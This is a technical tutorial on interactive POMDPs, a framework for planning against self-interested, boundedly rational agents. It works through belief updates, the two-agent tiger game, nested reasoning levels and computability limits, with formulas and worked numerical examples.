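# Interactive POMDPs: planning against boundedly rational, self-interested agents, and the three curses that limit it

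## Planning under uncertainty, alone and beside another agent

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, is a mathematical model for planning. It describes how one agent (a program, a robot or a person) can choose its actions when it cannot fully see the world and other agents are pursuing their own aims. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011; first published in a journal in 2005) set out the model in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. The planner assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and to what the other agents believe and want, and therefore to what they will do next.

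Software traders in an electronic market face this kind of problem, as does an autonomous car navigating a junction with human drivers. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) gives both examples and describes the other agents in such settings as self-interested and boundedly rational. A self-interested agent acts to increase its own reward, which may conflict with the planner's, coincide with it or be unrelated to it. A boundedly rational agent has limited cognition and limited time to decide, so it may not choose the action that best serves its own goals.

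Solving I-POMDPs takes a lot of computation, and most research on them is about reducing it. The model extends an older one for a single agent, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

### The POMDP

A POMDP has six parts:

- $S$, the states the world can be in;
- $A$, the actions open to the agent;
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
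- $\Omega$, the observations the agent can receive;
- $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
- $R(s,a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The last part of the problem is an optimality criterion. The agent may maximise its expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or over infinitely many steps, with each later step's reward discounted by another factor of $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1.

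The agent needs memory because it receives observations and never the state. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates this with a world of two states that look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of $r$, while the other action leaves it in place and gives $-r$. The action that works in one state fails in the other. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that could see the state would collect a discounted total of 10. An agent that can't see the state and has no memory gets at best −8 if it always repeats one action, and an expected total of 0 if it tosses a coin at every step. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two and collect at least 8.

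Storing the whole history of actions and observations would serve as memory, but the record grows without limit. A belief can replace it. A belief $b$ is a probability distribution over states, and it is a sufficient statistic: once the agent has computed it correctly, the full history would not improve any decision. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \beta\, O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

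The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely the observation would be in that state, and $\beta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Planning now means choosing an action for every belief. With $t$ steps to go, the value of a belief is the best total the agent can expect from it:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_{s} b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V_{t-1}(b^{a,o}) \Big]$$

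Here $b^{a,o}$ is the updated belief, and $V_0$ is zero. The first sum is the immediate reward. The second averages over everything the agent might observe next, so an action that earns nothing now can still have value if it improves later choices.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so no computer can apply this equation to each in turn. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain the way round this. A conditional plan (they call it a policy tree) fixes a first action and then, for each observation that might follow, a shorter plan to continue with. If $p$ is a plan that starts with action $a$ and continues with plan $p_o$ after observation $o$, its value in state $s$ is

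$$\alpha_p(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{o} O(s',a,o)\, \alpha_{p_o}(s')$$

The list of these values, one per state, is the plan's alpha vector. The plan's value at a belief $b$ is the weighted average $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s)$, which forms a straight line over the space of beliefs (or a flat plane, with more states). $V_t(b)$ is the height of the highest line at $b$, so for any finite horizon, a finite set of vectors gives the exact value of every belief. The surface sags in the middle and rises towards the corners because an agent that is nearly sure of the state can usually choose better than an unsure one.

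### The tiger game

In the standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. Whenever the agent opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door and starts again. The agent's belief can be represented by a single number $p$, the probability that the tiger is on the left.

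Suppose one step remains. Opening the left door has an expected value of $10 - 110p$, opening the right door has an expected value of $110p - 100$, and listening has a value of −1 for every $p$. Opening the left door is best when $p < 0.1$, and opening the right door is best when $p > 0.9$. Between those two beliefs the agent does best to listen, even though it has no later step in which to use what it hears, because opening a door risks finding the tiger. At $p = 0.5$, for example, opening either door has an expected value of −45.

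With more steps to go the growls start to matter. From a belief of 0.5, a growl on the left gives

$$p' = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

which is still short of 0.9. A second growl on the left raises the belief to about 0.97, and opening the right door is then worth about 6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the belief goes back to exactly 0.5.

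A plan for the two-step game specifies one of three first actions and then one of three second actions for each of the two possible growls, which makes 27 plans. Five of them are enough to include an optimal plan for every belief. The belief ranges in the table below come from Kaelbling and colleagues, and the two middle columns give the alpha vectors, calculated without discounting.

| Plan | Value if tiger is left | Value if tiger is right | Best when $p$ is |
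|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open left whatever the growl | −101 | 9 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Listen, then open left after a right growl, otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Listen, then open right after a left growl, otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Listen, then open right whatever the growl | 9 | −101 | 0.98 to 1 |

All five begin with listening. Opening a door first never does better, because the tiger then moves, and the agent has one step left and no information. Over a long discounted game, the best policy from an even start is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then open the opposite door. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the required lead rises from two growls to five.

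Discarding the other 22 plans greatly reduces computation. In *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun give the worst case for one more step of planning. The number of old vectors is raised to the power of the number of observations, then multiplied by the number of actions. Without pruning, this gives $3 \times 27^2 = 2{,}187$ candidate plans for three steps and more than 14 million for four. A solver that keeps only the five useful vectors has 75 candidates to examine at the third step. Pruning also takes computation, since checking whether a vector is useful requires solving a linear program, and in practice the number of remaining vectors still tends to grow exponentially with the horizon.

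### A second agent, treated as noise

Now put a second agent, $j$, at the same doors as the planner, $i$. Whenever $j$ opens a door the tiger moves, so the next state depends on both agents' actions. A POMDP has no place for $j$. The planner can still use one by fixing a probability for each of $j$'s actions and averaging them into the dynamics:

$$\bar{T}(s,a_i,s') = \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j)\, T(s,a_i,a_j,s')$$

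From then on, $i$ treats $j$'s actions as random noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through an example in which $j$ opens the left door with probability 0.1, opens the right door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. These probabilities follow if $i$ considers every belief $j$ could hold equally likely and $j$ has one step left, because $j$ then opens a door only when its belief lies in the top or bottom tenth of the range.

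With one step to go, the noise changes nothing, since the tiger's later movements cannot affect the reward. Over longer horizons growls lose value, because at each step there is now a 0.2 chance that the tiger has been placed afresh. Before $i$ hears the next growl, its belief therefore changes from $p$ to $0.8p + 0.1$. After one growl on the left the belief is 0.85, as before. It then falls to 0.78, and a second growl on the left raises it to about 0.95 instead of 0.97. This reduces the value of opening the right door from about 6.7 to about 4.8. However many growls come from the left, the belief never exceeds about 0.977, whereas a lone agent's belief would approach certainty.

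Some of this loss is unavoidable, because $j$ does disturb the tiger. The more serious defect is that the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 never change, so the planner cannot learn from experience whether $j$ is cautious or reckless. It also cannot reason that $j$, having just listened, probably heard much the same growl and is now closer to opening a particular door. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's two-agent version of the game, a planner that tracks $j$'s beliefs predicts at one point that $j$ will listen with probability 0.966, while the noise model still uses 0.8. Better predictions lead to better plans, and in their example the explicit model has a higher value than the noise model at horizons of two and three steps.

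### Teams and equilibria

Two established approaches, the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) and the I-POMDP, do treat the other agent as a decision-maker. *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts* (Doshi, 2012) presents them as complementary. In a Dec-POMDP, several agents each see only part of the world but share a single reward. A solver works out what every agent should do, typically in one central computation before they act, and each agent then carries out its part. This depends on the agents' willingness to follow the plan. A rival trader has no reason to follow it, and there is no common reward for the solver to maximise. An I-POMDP determines only what one agent should do given its beliefs, but it applies to both cooperative and competitive problems.

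The other approach is game theory's. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the rest, so nobody gains by deviating alone. This suits self-interested agents, but it often fails to tell any one of them how to act. Doshi and Rabinovich (2013), in *Self-Interested Decision Making in Sequential Multiagent Settings*, give the example of two ambulance services and two accident sites, each of which needs both crews. If both go to the first site, the services earn 2 and 1; if both go to the second, they earn 1 and 2; if they split up, each loses 1. Meeting at the first site is an equilibrium, and so is meeting at the second. A dispatcher who knows all this still does not know where to send the ambulance. There is a third equilibrium, in which each service picks its preferred site with probability 3/5, but then they miss each other 52% of the time and each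 expects only 0.2. (The tutorial describes this equilibrium as an even coin toss worth 1/4, which is not quite right: against a coin toss, each service would do better always to choose its preferred site.)

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this defect non-uniqueness and name a second, incompleteness. An equilibrium strategy is a best response to opponents who play their own parts in the same equilibrium. If the planner has reason to think they will deviate, as is usual with boundedly rational opponents, the equilibrium does not show how to exploit the deviation or guard against it. Hoang and Low add that equilibrium methods assume players will not form coalitions to deviate together, which people often do.

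Kadane and Larkey (1983), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, proposed that a player should treat opponents' choices like any other uncertain event, assigning them probabilities and maximising expected reward. I-POMDPs descend from that view. John Harsanyi objected, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that this ignores important information, namely that the players are rational and expect one another to be rational. The objection matters when players do expect this of one another, but Kadane and Larkey regarded whether they do as a question of fact about the particular players, according to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. Mutual rationality is also not enough to derive an equilibrium, so standard derivations add a common prior, an assumption that the players' beliefs about each other are already correct. Ismail (2022)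 proves that in games with many players, mutual knowledge of rationality and mutual knowledge of correct beliefs can contradict each other. The two are consistent in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The practical case for equilibrium is also strongest in zero-sum games. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that an equilibrium strategy in these games guarantees a certain expected payoff against every possible opponent, and that no strategy has a better guarantee. A player who uses it needs no prior over opponents' minds, but one who models the opponent does. McCracken and Bowling warn in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that many modelling methods could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they cannot model.

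More data does not always correct a poor prior, either. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, examines a leading method that samples a few candidate strategies from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the opponent's play. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 80% of the time, and the three candidates play it 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. No mixture of the candidates plays rock more than 50% of the time, so the model stays wrong however long the game lasts. Ganzfried gives an algorithm that converges on the true strategy if the opponent's strategy stays fixed and play reveals enough to identify it. Still, the sampling method has significantly outperformed equilibrium play in experiments against weak opponents.

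Outside two-player zero-sum games, an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy generally has no such guarantee, as in the ambulance dispatcher's case. This is the main reason to accept the need for a prior over models of the other agents when they are merely self-interested. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept this need openly and list the choice of a suitable prior among the problems they leave unsolved.

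## How an interactive POMDP represents another agent

A planner needs a definition of what counts as a model of another agent before it can hold a prior over such models. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi put the models inside the state. An I-POMDP planner is therefore uncertain about pairs of a physical state and a possible model of the other agent, whereas a POMDP planner is uncertain only about the physical world.

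### The definition

For an agent $i$ that shares its environment with one other agent $j$, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define an I-POMDP by six parts:

- $IS_i = S \times M_j$, the interactive states, where $S$ contains the physical states and $M_j$ the possible models of $j$;
- $A = A_i \times A_j$, the joint actions, one from each agent;
- $T_i(s,a_i,a_j,s')$, the probability that the joint action leads from physical state $s$ to physical state $s'$;
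- $\Omega_i$, the observations $i$ can receive;
- $O_i(s',a_i,a_j,o_i)$, the probability that $i$ observes $o_i$ when the joint action has led to $s'$;
- $R_i(is,a_i,a_j)$, the reward to $i$ for the joint action in interactive state $is$.

With more than two agents, an interactive state includes a model of each of the others.

In the two-agent tiger game, an agent that listens hears a growl, as before, and also a sign of what the other agent did: a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence. The sign is correct with probability 0.9, and each of the two wrong signs has probability 0.05. An agent that opens a door learns nothing, because all six combinations of growl and sign are then equally likely. Each agent's reward depends only on its own action and the tiger's position, so $j$ can affect $i$'s reward only by changing the tiger's position.

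The definition also lets $i$'s reward depend on the model of $j$. A teaching program, for instance, could earn a reward when its pupil believes something true. In most applications, the reward depends on the physical state but not on the model.

A model of $j$ is a triple $m_j = \langle h_j, f_j, O_j \rangle$, where $h_j$ is the history of observations that $j$ has received, $f_j$ is a function that turns any such history into probabilities for $j$'s next action, and $O_j$ describes how the environment supplies $j$ with observations. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi require $f_j$ to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate it, but they do not require $j$ to want or believe anything.

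### Types, frames and simpler models

Models that attribute no beliefs or goals to $j$ are subintentional. The simplest is the no-information model, in which $j$ takes each of its actions with equal probability. In fictitious play, $i$ assumes that $j$ draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, and estimates that distribution from experience. A finite-state machine can represent more complicated behavior, such as listening twice and then opening the left door.

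An intentional model treats $j$ as an agent that chooses the best action in light of what it believes. It consists of a type,

$$\theta_j = \langle b_j, A_j, \Omega_j, T_j, O_j, R_j, OC_j \rangle$$

where $b_j$ is $j$'s belief and $OC_j$ is its optimality criterion, such as the number of steps it plans ahead. Everything in the type except the belief makes up the frame, $\hat\theta_j$, so that $\theta_j = \langle b_j, \hat\theta_j \rangle$. To predict $j$'s action, $i$ solves $j$'s planning problem. If several actions tie for best, $i$ gives them equal probability, and it gives every other action a probability of zero.

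In the tiger game, two types with the same frame may differ because only one has heard a growl. Two types with the same belief may also act differently because their frames differ. Suppose $j$ has one step left and considers both doors equally likely to hide the tiger. If the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100, $j$ listens. If the penalty is only 10, $j$ opens a door, because opening has an expected value of 0 and listening has an expected value of $-1$. In their worked examples, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that $i$ knows $j$'s frame and is uncertain only about its belief.

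### Two assumptions about autonomy

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent's actions do not directly change another agent's model, which they call the model non-manipulability assumption. Without it, $i$ could have an action that rewrites $j$'s beliefs or reward function, because an action in a POMDP can change any part of the state and an interactive state includes $j$'s model. Agent $i$ can still influence what $j$ believes, but only by changing the environment in a way that $j$ can observe. For example, $i$ can bluff, speak to $j$ if the sound is part of the physical state, or cover $j$'s camera if $S$ includes the camera's condition.

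The second assumption, model non-observability, is that agents cannot directly observe each other's models, so $i$ has to infer $j$'s belief and preferences from their effects. $i$ may not see $j$'s actions either, whereas players in the usual stochastic and Bayesian games observe each other's actions. In the tiger game, $i$'s only evidence of what $j$ does is the unreliable creaks.

Both assumptions appear in the definition, where $T_i$ and $O_i$ take physical states, not models, as inputs. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, cite this as an example of a formalism with built-in psychological content, namely that agents cannot read or control one another's minds.

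The belief update that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive from these assumptions adds the restriction that $j$'s frame stays fixed for the whole interaction, so $j$'s beliefs can change but its goals and abilities cannot. To represent a driver who grows tired, a modeller would have to include tiredness in the physical state and let the driver's behaviour depend on it.

### Harsanyi's types and the Recursive Modeling Method

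The word "type" comes from game theory. In a game of incomplete information, players may not know one another's payoffs. Harsanyi proposed in the 1960s that a player's type should contain all the private information relevant to its decisions, including its beliefs about the other players' types. Those types also contain beliefs, so the nesting never ends. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), game theorists first dealt with infinitely nested beliefs in games of this kind.

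The I-POMDP also builds on the Recursive Modeling Method, which Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995) developed in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* for a single decision by one agent among others. The agent represents its own situation and the other agents' situations as payoff matrices, along with what the others may think about everyone else. The method already distinguished intentional, sub-intentional and no-information models. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee give furniture as an example of something to model sub-intentionally, since one can expect it to stay where it is.

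The main example has two robots, $i$ and $j$, and two observation points. Information from point 1 is worth 2 and information from point 2 is worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either one gathers, but each robot's travel reduces only its own reward. Going to point 1 reduces $i$'s reward by 1, and going to point 2 reduces it by 2. For $j$, these reductions are reversed. Trees stand between $j$ and point 2, and $i$ assigns a probability of 0.1 to $j$ being able to see through them.

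Robot $i$ begins at the deepest level of its model. It does not know how $j$ predicts $i$'s behaviour, so it assumes that $j$ considers all of $i$'s actions equally likely. If $j$ cannot see point 2, it can only go to point 1, with an expected payoff of 0, or stay put, with an expected payoff of 1, so it stays put. If $j$ can see point 2, its best action is to go there. Robot $i$ therefore predicts that $j$ will stay put with probability 0.9 and go to point 2 with probability 0.1. Robot $i$'s expected payoff is then 1.4 for going to point 1, 2 for going to point 2 and 0.4 for staying put, so it goes to point 2. If $i$ thought the chance that $j$ could see point 2 was above 0.25, it would go to point 1 and leave the better point to $j$.

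Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that the nesting must end because a real agent eventually runs out of information about what others think. They say that a no-information model at that depth faithfully summarises an infinite structure in which every type is equally likely. This seems right only if the agent also knows nothing about the other's payoffs. In the tiger game, for example, the noise model's 0.8 probability that $j$ will listen came from knowing $j$'s payoffs, and under the no-information model it would be one third.

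The I-POMDP kept the three kinds of model and added a physical state that changes over time, imperfect observations and planning over many steps.

### Building the levels

An intentional model of $j$ includes $j$'s belief about $i$, which may include a belief about $j$'s belief, and so on. To stop the regress, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the models from the bottom up. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the set of all probability distributions over $X$. At level 0 an agent has beliefs about the physical state only:

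$$b_{j,0} \in \Delta(S), \qquad \Theta_{j,0} = \{\langle b_{j,0}, \hat\theta_j\rangle\}$$

The set $\Theta_{j,0}$ contains $j$'s level-0 types. Each of them is an ordinary POMDP that treats $i$'s actions as noise. At level 1, agent $i$ has beliefs about the physical state and $j$'s level-0 type:

$$IS_{i,1} = S \times \Theta_{j,0}, \qquad b_{i,1} \in \Delta(S \times \Theta_{j,0})$$

Swapping the agents' names gives $j$'s level-1 beliefs, $b_{j,1} \in \Delta(S \times \Theta_{i,0})$. Combined with $j$'s frames, they make up the set $\Theta_{j,1}$, which $i$ reasons about at level 2:

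$$IS_{i,2} = S \times \Theta_{j,1}, \qquad b_{i,2} \in \Delta(S \times \Theta_{j,1})$$

The pattern continues to any chosen level $l$. These formulas leave out subintentional models, which can be added at every level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's original definition also lets a level-2 agent consider both level-0 and level-1 types of $j$, while many later papers include only the level just below. *NestRL* (2026), a method for training AI systems to work with people, uses the narrower version. It equates the levels with orders of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. A level-1 agent reasons about what its partner will do, and a level-2 agent reasons about how its partner reasons about it.

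The table shows what $i$ must represent in the tiger game if it knows $j$'s frame.

| Level of $i$ | What $i$ is uncertain about | What specifies the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tiger's position | One number between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | The tiger's position and the number $j$ assigns to it | Two density curves, one for each position of the tiger |
| 2 | The tiger's position and $j$'s pair of curves | Two distributions over pairs of curves |

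For example, a level-1 agent $i$ that knows nothing about the tiger or about $j$'s belief has two flat curves, each with an area of 0.5. If $i$ is certain that $j$ considers both doors equally likely, each curve narrows to a spike where $j$'s belief is 0.5.

The modeller still has to choose the noise at level 0, and this choice affects every level above it. If a level-0 $j$ expects $i$ to listen with probability 0.8, as in the noise model described earlier, two growls from the left raise its belief that the tiger is on the left to about 0.95. If it instead expects $i$ to pick each of the three actions with probability one third, it thinks the tiger is likely to have moved between the growls, and its belief reaches only about 0.90. With one step remaining, that is barely enough to make opening a door better than listening. A level-1 $i$ would predict a more hesitant $j$ in the second case.

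### Beliefs about curves of any shape

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014; first published in a journal in 2009) describes a new difficulty at level 2. A level-1 belief consists of density curves, which can have any shape, and a level-2 belief has to assign probabilities to all such curves.

Suppose $j$'s two curves in the tiger game are cubic polynomials. Each has four coefficients, and the areas under the two curves must add up to 1, so seven numbers determine the pair. A level-2 belief is then a distribution over seven variables for each position of the tiger, which is unwieldy but possible to write down. If the polynomials can have any degree, there is no fixed number of variables. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz generalize this by measuring a curve's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it, which has no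 upper limit. They conclude that a belief at level 2 or above is, in its general form, only a partial function, meaning that it assigns no probability to some of the lower-level beliefs it should cover.

The result applies to fully general beliefs, and restricting the beliefs avoids the problem. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest limiting the number of parameters. Their experiments use a level-2 belief that gives equal probability to just two level-1 beliefs, one in which $j$ knows nothing about what $i$ believes and one in which $j$ thinks $i$ probably knows where the tiger is. A planner with this belief rules out every other level-1 belief before the interaction begins. This makes choosing a prior harder at level 2.

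### Infinite nesting and self-reference

Without a maximum level, $i$'s belief would contain a belief of $j$'s that contains a belief of $i$'s, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that the equations for updating beliefs and choosing actions still make sense, but their solutions are only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can approach the answer but never finish calculating it.

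An agent that is itself a program also faces a limit, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi trace to the game theorist Ken Binmore. No program can take the text of any opponent's program and always finish with the best response. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and $i$ wins if the choices match while $j$ wins if they differ. If $i$ had such a program, someone could write a program for $j$ that works out what $i$'s program will choose when it reads $j$'s program, and chooses the opposite. Agent $i$'s program would then lose, so it would not have found the best response. The reasoning resembles Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every other program will eventually halt.

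The obstacle depends on the game. In the ambulance problem, where both services want to meet, one service's program can simulate the other's and send its crew to the same site. If the simulation never ends, the crews still meet as long as both go to the same site by default.

Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, prove a related result. In a large class of repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a computer program can play some strategies to which no program can play a best response. Even an $i$ that knew $j$'s program exactly might be unable to respond optimally. This limit matters less in practice because it applies only to exact best responses. Under discounting, rewards in the distant future count for little, so $i$ could get as close to the optimum as it liked by simulating a known strategy over a long enough horizon.

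Finite nesting avoids the loop. A level-2 $i$ simulates a level-1 $j$, which simulates a level-0 $i$, where the recursion ends. But $i$ may then assign zero probability to the opponent it actually faces. If both agents are at level 1, each is certain that the other is at level 0 or subintentional, and both are wrong. Their priors lack what game theorists call a grain of truth, which requires each player to assign positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi noted that known convergence results for learning in games depend on a condition of this kind, and left open how to meet it.

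*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a solution for players with mutually recursive beliefs. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and picks one consistent set of answers for all players. With this oracle, each player's best strategy is among the strategies that the other players consider possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar oracle to define agents that can predict environments containing agents like themselves. The strategies in the first paper are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, but there is generally no way to compute how close a guess is. Unlimited mutual modelling is therefore consistent, but a planner with a deadline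 still has to approximate it.

### What kind of bounded rationality this is

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe an agent at level $l$ as boundedly optimal, meaning that its plan is the best one given its beliefs, which cover only agents that reason less deeply than it does. Against a more sophisticated opponent, it may predict the wrong actions and choose the plan that is best against those predicted actions.

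Within its level, however, each modelled agent makes no mistakes. In the tiger game with one step left, an intentional $j$ that is 89% sure the tiger is on the left will certainly listen, and one that is 91% sure will certainly open the right door. A person would hardly switch so sharply. If a real $j$ opens a door by mistake, $i$ will tend to conclude that $j$ had an unusual belief, because an intentional model doesn't allow for mistakes. Perfect optimisation is also unrealistic for an agent with limited time. Even a level-0 $j$ has to solve a POMDP, which is PSPACE-hard for finite horizons (at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory) and undecidable for infinite ones.

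A modeller can relax this assumption in several ways. A short horizon in $j$'s frame represents an agent that does not look far ahead, and a finite-state machine can represent one that follows habits or acts partly at random. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also propose, for later work, "complete" types that include an agent's processor speed and memory. These would make predictions more accurate but the model more complex.

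*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) presents the finite depth of reasoning as a fundamental limitation of I-POMDPs. This criticism is fair if the opponents are other planning programs, which can reason as deeply as their computing resources allow, but it is weaker if the opponents are people who stop after a level or two of reasoning.

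## Updating beliefs about beliefs, and choosing an action

An I-POMDP agent $i$ revises its belief after each action and observation, as a POMDP agent does, but it must also account for the other agent, $j$. The next physical state depends partly on $j$'s action, which $i$ may not have seen and must predict from its models of $j$. Agent $j$ has also made an observation and changed its own belief, so $i$ must estimate what $j$ could have observed and what $j$ would now believe.

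### The belief update

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive the following rule for the new probability of a physical state $s'$ paired with a type $\theta_j'$:

$$b_i'(s',\theta_j') = \beta \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b_i(s,\theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, T_i(s,a_i,a_j,s')\, O_i(s',a_i,a_j,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a_i,a_j,o_j)\, \tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j')$$

The outer sum covers only the types $\theta_j$ that have the same frame as $\theta_j'$, because frames do not change. The factors have these meanings:

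- $b_i(s,\theta_j)$ is the probability that $i$ gave to the old state and the old type.
- $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$ is the probability that a $j$ of that type takes action $a_j$. To find it, $i$ solves $j$'s planning problem.
- $T_i$ is the probability that the two actions together lead from $s$ to $s'$.
- $O_j$ is the probability that $j$ then observes $o_j$.
- $\tau$ is 1 if a $j$ that held belief $b_j$, took action $a_j$ and observed $o_j$ would now hold belief $b_j'$. Otherwise it is 0.
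- $O_i$ is the probability of what $i$ itself observed.
- $\beta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi split the calculation into prediction and correction. Prediction uses everything except $O_i$ and $\beta$. For each interactive state it considered possible, agent $i$ predicts $j$'s action, moves the physical state forward and updates $j$'s belief once for every observation $j$ might have received. Since $i$ never learns which observation $j$ received, it keeps all the resulting beliefs and weights them by $O_j$. In the correction step, $i$ multiplies each predicted probability by $O_i$, adds up the results for $j$'s different actions and rescales the total by $\beta$.

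Subintentional models need less work because they supply the probabilities of $j$'s actions directly, and $i$ only has to add the new observation to $j$'s history. If $i$ models $j$ as a finite-state machine, for example, the observation moves the machine to its next state.

### Where the update calls itself

Computing $\tau$ means doing $j$'s belief update. If $j$ is at level 0, this is the ordinary POMDP update, with $i$'s actions treated as noise. If $j$ is at level 1, it is the equation above with the agents' names exchanged. The exchanged equation contains a $\tau$ for the beliefs of a level-0 $i$, where the recursion stops.

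Computing $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$ involves a second recursion. To find $j$'s best action, $i$ has to look ahead through the beliefs $j$ could come to hold, and each step of that search requires updating $j$'s beliefs again.

In a level-2 calculation, the level-0 $i$ is only $j$'s model of $i$. The real $i$ may have heard three growls from the left, but these do not enter the level-0 belief directly, because $j$ did not hear them. Agent $j$ has to consider everything $i$ might have heard, and the real $i$ has to simulate $j$ doing so.

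Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz give a procedure for the level-0 update that averages over the other agent's possible actions twice, once in the transition probabilities and once in the observation probabilities. In the tiger game, a creak is then equally likely whichever door hides the tiger, so a level-0 $j$ that listens learns only from the growls.

### One growl in the tiger game

In the two-agent tiger game, growls are 85% accurate, and the creaks and silences that hint at the other agent's action are 90% accurate. Research on Dec-POMDPs uses a different game with the same name. In the version described in *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012), each agent has only two possible observations, both about the tiger's location.

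Suppose $i$ thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and knows that $j$ thinks so too. $i$'s belief then assigns probability 0.5 to each of two interactive states: the tiger is on the left and $j$'s belief is 0.5, or the tiger is on the right and $j$'s belief is 0.5. (As before, a belief of 0.5 means the agent gives probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left.) Agent $i$ now listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

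In the prediction step, $i$ solves $j$'s planning problem at a belief of 0.5 and finds that $j$ will certainly listen. Both agents listen, so the tiger stays where it is. Agent $j$ then hears a growl, which moves its belief to 0.85 if the growl comes from the left or 0.15 if it comes from the right, so each of the two interactive states splits into two.

| Tiger | $j$ hears a growl from the | $j$'s new belief | Predicted probability | Probability of what $i$ heard | Corrected probability |
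|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | left | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| Left | right | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.1275 |
| Right | left | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| Right | right | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.1275 |

To get the last column, $i$ multiplies the two columns before it and divides each of the four products by their sum, 0.45. That sum is also the probability $i$ would have assigned in advance to hearing a left growl and no creak.

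The first two rows add up to 0.85, which is what a lone agent would believe after one growl. Before listening, $i$ thought $j$ was equally likely to end up leaning either way, but it now gives a probability of 0.745 (0.7225 + 0.0225) to $j$ leaning left. Agent $i$ did not hear $j$'s growl, but the growl it heard is evidence of where the tiger is, which affects what $j$ probably heard.

Agent $i$ has to keep all four numbers because $j$ is more likely to lean left when the tiger is on the left. If $i$ stored only the 0.85 for the tiger and the 0.745 for $j$ and multiplied them, it would get 0.63 for the first row instead of the correct 0.72.

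The silence made no difference here because agent $i$ was already certain that $j$ would listen, so the factor of 0.9 appears in every row and cancels. The factor for a creak would have cancelled too, and $i$ would have treated the creak as a false signal. Creaks are informative only when $i$ is unsure what $j$ did.

With one step left, $j$ opens a door only if its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9. Neither 0.15 nor 0.85 is extreme enough, so agent $i$ predicts that $j$ will listen again.

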